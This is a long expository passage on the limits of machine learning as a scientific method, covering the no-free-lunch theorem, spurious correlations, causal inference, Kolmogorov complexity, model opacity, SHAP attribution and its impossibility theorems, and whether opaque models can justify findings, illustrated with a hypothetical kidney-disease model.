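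Testing is also more practical for systems that people use rarely. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input would need 1.3 years of testing, while a flight-control program would need more than a million years. But someone has to know the right answer to each test, and for a new kidney patient the answer isn't known for five years.

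### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hoeffding's inequality applies to cases like those in the test. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that, for kinds of cases nobody has seen, all learning methods predict equally well when their accuracy is averaged over every way those cases could turn out. On that average, no method does better than guessing at yes-or-no outcomes.

Suppose a hospital records three yes-or-no facts about each patient, one of which is whether there is protein in the urine. That makes eight possible kinds of patient, and the hospital has seen six. Among those six, patients with protein in their urine fell ill and the others did not. One of the two unseen kinds has protein in the urine and the other doesn't. A sensible rule extends the pattern to both unseen kinds, but a perverse rule predicts the reverse for them.

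| What happens to the two unseen kinds (with protein, without protein) | Correct predictions, sensible rule | Correct predictions, perverse rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, ill | 1 | 1 |
| Ill, healthy | 2 | 0 |
| Healthy, ill | 0 | 2 |
| Healthy, healthy | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The same reasoning holds with more facts and more patients. For every possible world in which a prediction about an unseen kind of patient is right, there is another in which only the outcome for that kind of patient differs, making the prediction wrong.

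The usual reply is that the average gives every possible world equal weight, and in almost all of these worlds illness has no connection with anything. Someone who believed these worlds were equally likely would have to call the kidney model's success on 20,000 patients a coincidence, and would have no reason to expect it to work on the next new kind of patient. People instead assume that similar patients tend to have similar outcomes, and a learning method succeeds when the assumptions its designers built into it suit the problem.

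Scientists rely on an assumption of this sort too, as Hume saw. In *On the intelligibility of the universe*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2002) traces one form of it to Leibniz. Leibniz observed in 1686 that the world would have followed some rule however God had made it, and that people regard anything that follows an extremely complex rule as irregular. The mathematician Hermann Weyl concluded in 1932 that it is meaningless to say that laws govern nature without adding that they are mathematically simple. Einstein admitted in 1950 that a sceptic would call his faith in simple premises a "miracle creed", but replied that the development of science had borne it out to an amazing extent.

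The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust algorithms less than scientists. It does rule out the idea, popular around the time of Anderson's essay, that enough data could make assumptions unnecessary, but it doesn't show which assumptions to make. A physiologist who expects protein in the urine to matter can justify that assumption by what kidneys do, whereas the kidney team would find it hard even to state the assumptions built into its network about patients unlike any in the records.

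### Patterns that arise by chance

Suppose the hospital records 1,000 quantities for each patient, all unrelated to one another. They form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. An analyst who reports every pair with a p-value below 0.001 will report about 500 relationships, all false, because chance alone produces such a p-value once in a thousand tries. *Caveat emptor* (2019), a paper on the use of big data in human development, warns of this danger and of analysts who then publish only the results that suit them.

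Measuring more quantities makes the problem worse by producing more chance correlations, while adding patients eases it by making those correlations weaker. With 100 patients, a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to pass the threshold, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 100,000 patients, 0.01 is enough.

Statisticians have two remedies. The analyst can divide the conventional threshold of 0.05 by the number of pairs, which gives a threshold of about one in ten million and limits the probability of any false finding to 5 percent. Alternatively, the analyst can test the 500 candidates on new patients at the same threshold of 0.001, which leaves an average of half a false finding.

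The mathematicians Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, make a more radical argument against Anderson's claim that correlation suffices. They start from Ramsey theory, the study of how large a collection has to be before some regular pattern must appear in it. For example, among any six people at a party, there are always three who have all met before or three who are all strangers to one another. Suppose one of the six is Anna. She has either met at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. If she has met three, and any two of them have met each other, those two and Anna have all met. If no two of them have met, the three are all strangers to one another. The same reasoning works if three of the others are strangers to Anna.

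A theorem of Bartel van der Waerden gives a similar result for sequences. The eight digits 01100110 contain no three equal digits that are equally spaced. Adding a ninth digit always creates such a trio, because a 0 matches the zeros in positions 1 and 5, and a 1 matches the ones in positions 3 and 6. All 512 sequences of nine binary digits contain such a trio. For longer patterns of equally spaced equal digits, there is also a length beyond which every sequence must contain one, whether the digits come from hospital records or from tossing a coin.

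Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. This definition covers the patterns that any large enough database must contain. They add that almost all long sequences are random, meaning that no shorter description of them exists. From this they conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations in very large databases are spurious. They think data analysis can enrich the scientific method but not replace it.

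The theorems are correct, but they have little bearing on any existing database. In 2001, Timothy Gowers found the best proven upper bound on the length that guarantees k equal, evenly spaced digits. It is a tower of five 2s, each the exponent of the one below, with k + 9 at the top. Mathematicians suspect that the true lengths are far smaller, but Elwyn Berlekamp showed in 1968 that they also grow quickly. His result implies that 66 billion yes-or-no entries can be arranged so that no 32 evenly spaced entries are all equal. The patterns that a real database must contain because of its size are therefore tiny compared with the database, and no analyst would mistake one for a discovery.

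The second half of the argument has a different weakness. Most conceivable sequences are random, but hospital records are not drawn from all conceivable sequences. Calude and Longo's own figures indicate that ordinary files are not random. They cite a benchmark in which a compression program shortened files by 13.6 percent on average, and they calculate that a random sequence of 2,048 digits has less than one chance in 10⁸² of shrinking that much.

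Pawliuk and Waddell (2019), in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, make better use of the theory by treating the unavoidable patterns as a baseline. They rely on a formula that A. W. Goodman proved in 1959 for the smallest possible number of uniform trios, meaning groups of three people who have all met or are all strangers. Among six guests, at least two of the twenty possible trios must be uniform, and in a large crowd at least about a quarter must be. Pawliuk and Waddell applied the formula to US congressional voting records from 1984, which covered 435 members and 16 votes. They counted two members as similar if they differed on no more than a chosen number of those votes. The number of uniform trios was so far from the baseline that chance was not a credible explanation.

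Chance alone can make more than a quarter of trios uniform. If 90 percent of pairs count as similar, for example, the share will be about 73 percent even when the similarities are random. Pawliuk and Waddell therefore also calculated the share expected by chance at each cut-off. Chance patterns are a good reason to correct for the number of comparisons and to test findings on new data. The kidney finding has already passed a test of this kind, because the model did far better than chance on its held-out patients.

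### Identical records, different causes

A pattern that isn't due to chance may still have several possible causes. Suppose a hospital's records show only whether each patient took a drug and whether they recovered, and all four combinations are equally common. Half of the patients who took the drug recovered, and so did half of those who didn't take it, so the drug appears to do nothing.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe two small models that would both produce exactly these records. In the first, one coin toss decides whether a patient takes the drug and another decides whether the patient recovers, so the drug really does have no effect. The second contains four equally common types of patient:

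| Type | Takes the drug? | Recovers? | Would recover with the drug? | Would recover without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In this second model, giving the drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 percent. The benefit doesn't show in the records because it would go entirely to patients of type B, who never take the drug. Even with the records of a billion patients, no person or algorithm could tell which model was true.

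A randomised experiment can show which model is correct. If a coin toss assigns 1,000 patients to the drug and 1,000 to no treatment, about a quarter of each group will belong to each type. Under the first model, about 500 patients in each group will recover. Under the second, about 750 of the treated patients and 500 of the untreated ones will recover. The coin toss adds a fact missing from the original data, which is that treatment no longer depends on type.

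Records can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. In another hypothetical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74 percent of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't. Yet only 25 percent would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40 percent if nobody did. Doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom are naturally resistant to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients but kills the rest. A model trained on these records would correctly predict that people on the drug tend to survive, and would pass a held-out test, but a health official who acted on the correlation by giving everyone the drug would cause many deaths.

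The general result behind these examples is the causal hierarchy theorem, which uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question. Questions about seeing concern how common an outcome is among people who have some feature, written P(Y | X). Questions about doing concern how common it would be if someone imposed that feature on everybody, written P(Y | do(X)). Questions about imagining concern what would have happened to particular people if things had gone differently.

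The theorem describes the world by a structural causal model, which consists of a set of background factors with their probabilities and, for each observable thing, a function that determines its value from the background factors and other observable things. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that answers at one level almost never determine the answers at a higher level. "Almost never" means that if someone picked a causal model at random, using any smooth probability distribution, the probability of getting an exception would be zero. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every causal model there is another with the same observed frequencies but different effects of intervention.

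The proof constructs the rival model. If the observed quantities are related, a single hidden factor sets all of them in the rival model, so the frequencies stay the same even though no observed quantity affects another. If they are unrelated, the rival model contains a real effect that does not show up in the frequencies, like the drug's benefit to type B.

For the kidney model, this means that the distinction between prediction and advice is permanent. A held-out test can check the model's predictions, which concern seeing, but not whether treating the flagged patients would protect their kidneys, which concerns doing. For example, cancelling every urine test would lower patients' scores but would not protect their kidneys.

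Randomised trials also have a limit, at the next level up. One drug might do nothing for anybody, while another cures half of all patients and kills the other half, who would have recovered without it. If half of untreated patients recover, a trial of either drug will show a 50 percent recovery rate in both groups. When a treated patient dies, the trial can't show whether the drug caused the death. The painkiller team would have the same difficulty explaining what happened to any one of its patients.

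Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as proof that causal inference is impossible without experiments. Suppose doctors decide whom to treat using blood pressure and nothing else that affects recovery, and the records include blood pressure. An analyst can then compare treated and untreated patients within each blood-pressure group and average the differences, weighting each group by its size. The result is correct if the doctors do decide this way, but that assumption comes from knowing how they behave rather than from the records. Other methods assume that real effects never cancel out exactly in the data. An analyst using that assumption would conclude that the drug in the two-model example has no effect, which is right under the first model and wrong under the second.

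The philosopher Nancy Cartwright put the general point as "no causes in, no causes out". Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, write that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those for studying associations. The support for a causal claim therefore depends on the support for these assumptions, which a more accurate model does not strengthen.

### Proving that no pattern remains

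Even if the team looks only for patterns and makes no claims about causes, it might still want to show that its analysis is complete, meaning that no further pattern remains in the records. Brodie's complaint that nobody can prove such results complete is a theorem in this case, though it isn't specific to data science.

Mathematicians make the question exact by treating any set of records as a string of binary digits, or bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A typical record of two million coin tosses has a complexity of about two million bits because no program can do much better than listing the results. A pattern, in this sense, is anything that makes a shorter program possible. In the 1960s, Chaitin and Ray Solomonoff independently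 proposed that a scientific theory is also a kind of program for calculating observations, and that it is useful to the extent that it is shorter than the observations.

Showing that a string has a pattern is straightforward, because someone only has to write a short program and check that it prints the string. Scott Aaronson notes in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that nobody can compute the complexity of strings in general, but ordinary compression software gives useful upper limits, which researchers have used to measure how similar two DNA sequences are.

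Most long strings have almost no pattern. There are too few short programs for most strings to have one, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. But Chaitin (1974) found that it is hardly ever possible to prove that a particular string has no further pattern. For any consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms with rules that let a computer check proofs, there is a number L such that the system contains no proof that any specific string has a complexity greater than L.

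In *Surprises in Logic*, the mathematician John Baez (2016) gives a short version of the argument. A program goes through all possible proofs in order, checks each one, and stops when it finds a proof that some string has a complexity greater than L, then prints that string. Suppose the proof checker and the other instructions take up 20,000 bits, and L is 21,000. Writing L into the program takes another 15 bits, for a total of 20,015. If the program found such a proof, it would print a string that, according to the proof, needs a program of more than 21,000 bits. This is a contradiction, so in a consistent system the search never succeeds. The argument works for any sufficiently large L, because writing L down takes far fewer than L bits.

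The limit is surprisingly low. For one version of the programming language LISP, Chaitin put it at no more than 2,359 bits above the length of the axioms. A programmer whom Baez consulted estimated a few thousand bytes for standard arithmetic and an ordinary programming language. The exact value depends on the language, and an odd choice of language can make it as large or small as one likes. Suppose the hospital's records fill 100 megabytes, and the shortest program anyone has found that reproduces them is 40 megabytes long. With a limit of a few kilobytes, nobody could prove that a ten-kilobyte program can't do the same.

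The theorem applies whether a person or an algorithm found the pattern, because it covers every proof that someone could write out and check within the system. Chaitin (2015) concludes in *An Algorithmic God* that scientists can almost never be sure they have the best theory. Newton could not have proved that no shorter account of the planets' observed positions existed, and the painkiller researchers can't prove this about their trial data. If scientists accepted only findings that were provably complete in this sense, they would have to give up nearly everything they know.

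A finding can still be true or useful without being complete. Kolmogorov complexity concerns programs that reproduce the records down to the last digit, including measurement noise and typing errors, which doctors don't need. The team can also prove more limited claims. It can calculate the correlation for all 499,500 pairs of quantities and show that none exceeds a certain value. It can also run every program up to 30 bits long for a million steps each and report that none printed the records in that time. But no search of the records will find a pattern involving the patients' diet or work, because the hospital never recorded those.

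## Why explaining a model does not explain the phenomenon it predicts

The kidney team has so far used only records and test scores, but it could also examine the trained model. There are several methods for identifying which inputs a model relied on, and one of them might indicate that most of the scores depend on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. If the team then announced a discovery about how the disease develops, it would be using, in Brodie's terms, an explanation of the model as an interpretation of the result. That inference can fail because the account of the model may be wrong, and even a correct account may be a poor guide to the disease.

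### What makes a trained model opaque

Under the philosopher Paul Humphreys's influential 2009 definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements that matter for assessing its result. The opacity is "essential" if human nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, and he attributed much of their opacity to their speed and complexity. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed is irrelevant. Even a trivial calculation runs too fast to follow, but anyone can check it afterwards from the code and the logs. Slowing a program down doesn't help if checking it would then take longer than a lifetime, and tracing one input to its output reveals little about how the program handles other inputs.

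Humphreys later described a further difficulty with neural networks, representational opacity, a term in the title of *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (Alvarado and Humphreys, 2017). In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) explains that the difficulty arises because a network's representations are implicit and distributed. Whereas a physics equation has one symbol for mass and another for velocity, a network uses many nodes together to represent one feature, and each of those nodes also helps represent others. People have to infer what a pattern of activity refers to, often without a method for doing so, and it may refer to something for which they have no concept.

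Creel divides transparency into three kinds, any of which can exist without the others:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Climate models lose it as programmers add "kludges", local fixes that keep the program running but have no basis in theory.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey lacked it for two standard cosmology packages, and found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results.
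- Run transparency is knowing what happened on a specific occasion, with specific hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, for example, and nobody could discover that by reading the code.

Engineers know how a neural network was trained and can inspect every weight, but they don't know what rule the weights implement. Creel concludes that they lack functional transparency. Run transparency includes knowing how people collected the data, so the kidney team also lacks run transparency until it finds out why doctors order the urine test.

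The philosopher Florian Boge makes a different distinction, between how a network changes in response to data and what it picks up from the data. Researchers can learn about one without the other. In a particle physics study he discusses, researchers adjusted the data so that a chosen quantity, such as a particle's mass, no longer carried any information. When the network then performed no better than guessing, they knew it had depended on that quantity, although they had learned nothing about how it had changed during training.

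Training is hard to understand even for people who can watch every step. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, attribute this "learning opacity" to features that training shares with complex natural systems. One is sensitivity to the starting point, which they illustrate with a formula from population biology that repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 leads to 0.53, while 0.52 leads to 0.996. Training a network is similarly sensitive to the rule for choosing its initial weights. In experiments they cite, changing only the settings of that rule altered the test error by up to 12 percentage points, and in one case determined whether training settled on a solution at all.

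Feedback also makes networks hard to explain. Each training step changes a weight by an amount that depends on the current values of the other weights, and that change affects the next step for all of them, so no simple chain of causes leads from one patient's record to one weight. Stein and Raidl add that networks are sensitive to their training data. They argue that removing these features would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some opacity may be irreducible. The comparison with the population formula is loose, because their evidence about starting points concerns the choice of rule for setting the initial weights, not tiny changes in individual weights.

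How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Ratti points out that cancer researchers can use an opaque model to sort tumours into classes and then check the classes against clinical and laboratory measurements. The same model is of little use to a biologist who wants to know which molecules act on which others, because nobody can translate so many interacting inputs into a mechanism.

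### How SHAP assigns credit to inputs

Researchers who want to know what a model is using often turn to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the trained model's behaviour. One of the best-known methods is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes each input as a player and the prediction as the payout.

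Take a cut-down kidney model with two yes-or-no inputs: whether a doctor ordered the urine test, and whether the patient's creatinine is high. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that half of all patients have a test order and half have high creatinine, independently of each other. The model gives these scores:

| Urine test ordered? | Creatinine high? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.03 |
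| No | Yes | 0.11 |
| Yes | No | 0.43 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.83 |

The average score is 0.35. A patient with both features scores 0.83, and SHAP divides the difference of 0.48 between the two inputs as follows:

1. Start from the average, 0.35, as if nothing were known about the patient.
2. Reveal the urine-test order. Patients with an order score 0.63 on average, so the order adds 0.28. Then reveal the high creatinine, which brings the score to 0.83 and adds 0.20.
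3. Start again and reveal the creatinine before the order. Patients with high creatinine score 0.47 on average, so creatinine now adds 0.12 and the order adds 0.36.
4. Average the two figures for each input. The order receives 0.32 and creatinine receives 0.16.

The credits add up to 0.48, as they should, and the order's credit is twice the creatinine's. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one method of assigning credits that add up like this has a certain set of desirable properties.

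SHAP divides the gap between this patient's score and the average score among the inputs, so an input's credit can differ from the effect of changing that input. The test order has a credit of 0.32, but if the doctor had not ordered the test, this patient's score would have dropped by 0.72, to 0.11.

The calculation has to cover every possible order of revealing the inputs, and ten inputs have about 3.6 million orders. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), computing the exact values is NP-hard, so no known method avoids a very rapid growth in computation as the number of inputs rises. The approximation in the original SHAP paper assumes that the inputs are independent. Hospital records violate this assumption because doctors order tests for patients whose other results look bad.

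### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that even exact credits can be useless for predicting what a model will do when an input changes. Its main theorem covers every method that is both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete, in a sense unrelated to either of Brodie's, if the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a baseline group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

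Two models that use only age can illustrate the problem. The patient is 60, and the baseline group has equal numbers of 30-year-olds and 80-year-olds. The scores follow straight lines between the ages in the table.

| Age | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 65 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Both models score the patient at 0.50 and average 0.30 over the baseline group, so any complete method must credit age with +0.20 in both. Yet a slightly older patient would score higher under Model A and lower under Model B. If Model A's score at age 30 were raised from 0.20 to 0.60, the baseline average would rise to 0.50 and the credit would fall to zero, even though the model's scores around age 60, near the patient, would be unchanged and still rise with age.

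The proof generalises this trick. For any behaviour near the patient and any credit, someone can construct a model that has both by changing its predictions far from the patient until the average reaches the required value. Linearity extends the result to models with many inputs, because the constructed model can ignore all but one of them.

A person who sees only the credits therefore has no guarantee of doing better than chance. For example, they might try to tell whether a model's score rises or falls as age varies slightly from the patient's. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the lowest probability of a correct answer across all rising models, plus the lowest across all falling models, can't exceed 1, which a coin toss already achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether an input matters at all. They cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign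 that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival, an inference that the theorem undermines.

The theorem applies when the input can vary around the patient's value, the baseline group includes people outside that range, and the class of possible models includes functions made of straight pieces, as it does for ordinary neural networks. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which these methods describe correctly. As stated, it also does not cover the urine-test order, which takes only two values.

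This is a worst-case result, and real training might produce only models on which SHAP works. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the credits to judge whether the output was sensitive to an input, and which way to move that input to raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as taking the slope of the model's output at the case in question, did much better on some of the tables but not on the images.

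Changing the input and running the model again is a duller approach, but it does come with a guarantee. For example, it can test whether a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray affects a model's output. If the output can't change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect an effect over 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to change together. For the urine-test order, the kidney team needs only two runs per patient, one with the order and one without. Comparing them would show exactly how the order affects the model's output, but it wouldn't explain the phenomenon the model predicts.

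### From the model to the phenomenon

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, ask what would follow if both the model and the explanation were as good as anyone could wish. They write f for the function that represents the phenomenon, h* for the trained model and g* for the explanation. The model approximates the phenomenon, and the explanation approximates the model:

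f ← h* ← g*

In the kidney case, f is the way a patient's condition in 2015 leads to disease or health by 2020, h* is the network with a million parameters, and g* might be a list of SHAP values.

Researchers test reliability by comparing the outputs of h* with what happened to the patients, and a good match gives people a reason to believe the model's predictions. They test faithfulness by comparing g* with h*, and a faithful explanation correctly describes what the model computes. A scientist who wants to understand the disease needs a justified claim about the structure of f, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. Even perfect reliability and faithfulness cannot establish that structure, because reliability depends only on the outcomes that f produces and faithfulness depends only on the model.

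Oh and Jin support this with three cases, each with wider agreement between the model and the phenomenon than the one before. The mismatch is easiest to detect in the networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained in 2021 to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Methods that highlight influential parts of an image correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label left and right. These markers differed between the positive and negative images, which came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The explanations were faithful to the networks, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy patches in the lungs. Telling the markers from the patches required knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

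In the next case, the misleading clue never fails. Suppose that sick patients everywhere lie in a slightly different position for their X-rays than healthy ones. A model that detects the position and a model that detects the disease will then make identical predictions on every available group of patients, so no test on those patients can tell the models apart. A sick patient who lay like a healthy one would make that possible, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to create the case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and either step requires knowledge that the model doesn't provide. The kidney team would have the same problem if doctors everywhere ordered the urine test when they were worried.

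### A perfect model with the wrong mechanism

In the final case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every input and uses no misleading clue. The gap remains, as a made-up example shows. Two drugs, A and B, are harmless separately but damage the kidneys when a patient takes both. Each one lowers the pressure that pushes blood through the kidney's filters by 20 units, and damage occurs if the pressure falls by more than 30. Let a be 1 if the patient takes drug A and 0 otherwise, and let b do the same for drug B. The phenomenon is then

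f(a, b) = 1 if 20a + 20b > 30, and 0 otherwise.

The trained model simply multiplies its two inputs, so h*(a, b) = a × b.

| Drug A | Drug B | Fall in pressure | Damage | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

The model is perfectly reliable because it is right for every possible input. Suppose we explain the model by saying that it multiplies the two inputs and contains no quantity to which each drug contributes separately. This explanation is perfectly faithful because it describes exactly what the model does. But someone who took it as a description of the kidney would wrongly conclude that the drugs act on each other, perhaps by forming a poison, and that either drug alone changes nothing. This mistake could affect treatment, because a drip that raised the pressure would protect a patient from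 the real mechanism but not from a poison.

SHAP would not help, because it uses only the scores for different inputs. The sum and the product give the same scores and therefore the same credits. Measuring the pressure in patients who take one of the drugs would expose the error, and so would giving some patients the drip. A perfect model would arguably need an input for the drip, but training it would require data from patients who had received one, and getting those data means intervening on the phenomenon.

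Another model might add up the two falls in pressure and compare the total with 30. A faithful explanation of that model would describe the kidney correctly. Oh and Jin answer that a scientist who believed this explanation would be right by luck, because the model that multiplies would have had equally good evidence of reliability and faithfulness.

A more promising response is to build the right structure into the model, for example by making it calculate a pressure before it predicts damage. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model can describe the phenomenon. However, the designers included that structure because they already knew or assumed it, and they specified it only down to a certain level of detail. Below that level, the model can calculate the pressure in a way that resembles nothing in the kidney's blood vessels.

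Anyone can read a × b, so opacity is again not the cause of the gap. Scientists have faced the same gap with formulas they devised themselves. In 1888, Johannes Rydberg published a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Physicists could read every symbol in it, but they could not explain why it worked until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom 25 years later.

### What explanations can still contribute

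The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target, rather than the model's opacity. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, moves a counter whenever too few of its neighbours share its colour, and even mild preferences produce separate districts. People can learn from this without knowing how a programmer implemented it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises Sullivan's view as being that it takes scientific evidence for the link to turn an account of how something could happen into an account of how it actually happens.

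Sullivan disagrees with Oh and Jin less than it seems. Sullivan stresses that an opaque model can yield understanding when enough evidence links the model to the phenomenon, and Oh and Jin stress that this evidence has to come from outside the model and its explanation. Physiologists already have a great deal of such evidence for creatinine, because they know how kidneys clear it from the blood, but the kidney team has none for the urine-test order.

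Oh had defended post-hoc explanation two years before writing the critique with Jin. Scientists often learn from descriptions they know to be false, as when physicists calculate with frictionless surfaces or with gases whose molecules take up no space. Oh argues that an explanation that only approximates a model could be useful in the same way, if researchers acknowledge its limits and test the hypotheses it suggests. The comparison is only partly fair, because a physicist usually knows what a frictionless surface leaves out and can estimate the resulting error, while someone reading SHAP credits usually can't. The two age models show that the credit may not even indicate the right direction.

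Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, are more critical. They argue that if a simpler model were completely faithful to a black box, the black box would no longer be one, so any such explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument overlooks partial explanations. The kidney team can be certain that removing the urine-test order lowers one patient's score from 0.83 to 0.11, even if they can't interpret the rest of the network.

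Oh and Jin leave room for a weaker use of explanations, as a source of hypotheses. Deciding which hypotheses are worth testing still requires outside knowledge, because a faithful explanation lists both genuine causes and accidents of the data. The two-drug model would still be valuable for this purpose. Its explanation is wrong about the mechanism, but it identifies a dangerous pair of drugs, possibly out of thousands of pairs, and a laboratory could then find out why they are dangerous.

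### What mechanistic interpretability changes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal components, such as its neurons and layers, carry out an algorithm together. It can reveal differences that SHAP cannot. In the two-drug example, it could show whether a network multiplies its inputs or adds up two falls in pressure. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not rule this out, because it limits only what people can infer from attribution scores. If researchers succeeded, they would achieve what Creel calls functional transparency, at least for the part of the network they understood.

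Oh cites proofs that it is typically NP-hard or worse to find concise circuits inside a network, meaning small groups of components that account for its behaviour. Such proofs rule out a method that works efficiently on every network, but researchers may still find such circuits in a specific network.

Even a complete account of the circuits would be a g* derived from h* alone, and Oh and Jin explicitly apply their argument to it. Suppose the researchers train two networks on the drug data from different starting weights, and find that one multiplies while the other adds and compares. Both accounts could be correct, and both networks would predict every case of kidney damage. To find out which network works like the kidney, someone would have to measure the pressure in a patient who takes only one of the drugs.

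## Whether a result can be justified without an explanation

A doctor could check the result by measuring that pressure, without knowing how either network makes its calculations, and Brodie accepts that such checks are sometimes possible. Philosophers disagree about what counts as such a check, and in particular about whether a model's own record of correct outputs does.

### Opaque models as a source of hypotheses

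Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that scientists can often ignore opacity altogether. His argument relies on the distinction between discovery and justification:

1. Opacity prevents justification only when the reasons for believing a claim lie inside the network.
2. Scientists can instead treat a network's output as a reason to investigate a hypothesis.
3. They can then support the hypothesis with a proof, theory or experiment that makes no reference to the network.
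4. When they do, nobody needs to understand the network to judge the finding.

His first case comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric quantities, such as its volume, and by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected that the two kinds were connected but didn't know precisely how. Davies and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. It was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input and found three quantities that mattered most. The mathematicians used these three to define a new property, the "natural slope", and conjectured how it relates to the signature. They constructed unusual knots that violated the first version of the conjecture,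 so they revised it. They then proved, without using the network, a theorem that limits how far the slope can differ from twice the signature in a large class of knots.

Duede argues that measuring the network's sensitivity was not a way of interpreting it, because the measurement concerned only the inputs, which were never opaque. He adds that the mathematicians could have found the same three inputs by trying different combinations.

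The second case concerns aftershocks. In Duede's account, the best existing theory predicted their locations with an AUC of 0.583. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random place that had an aftershock above a random place that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. DeVries and colleagues (2018) divided the map into small tiles and trained a network to predict which ones would have an aftershock within a year of the main earthquake. The network had an AUC of 0.85, and its probabilities bore little relation to the theory's, so the researchers looked for known physical quantities that matched them. Three quantities describing stress in the rock, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede holds that the improved theory's fit with first principles and its better predictions justify it, and that nobody has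 to know whether the network represents any of the three quantities.

The knot theorem is the clearer case, because its proof does not depend on the data that suggested it. The geophysicists, however, chose their three quantities because they matched the network's predictions. If those predictions reflected a quirk of the earthquake records, the quantities could reflect it too, and only aftershocks from outside those records would reveal it.

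Duede accepts that the argument no longer works when the output is itself the claim. In his example, protein folding, a biologist who uses a predicted structure for a protein that nobody has measured is relying on the network. Duede thinks validating such a claim will usually require access to the network's logic, unless there is a good reason to trust the output beyond its accuracy on held-out data. He says in a footnote that nobody has yet established a theory of knowledge that supplies such a reason.

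Both situations arise with the kidney model. The team could treat the importance of the urine-test order as a hint and ask the doctors about it, in which case the model's opacity would do no harm. But a score of 0.83 is a claim about a particular patient, and a doctor has to decide whether to act on it years before anyone can check it.

### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, had already proposed a theory of the kind that Duede found missing, though for computer simulations. They observe that nobody can check every step of a large simulation. If justification required such a check, scientists would not be justified in believing most simulation results. They propose a weaker requirement, which they call computational reliabilism: a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy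 results most of the time.

The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable way of forming beliefs to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a good cup from a reliable one makes it likely that the next will be good too, even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

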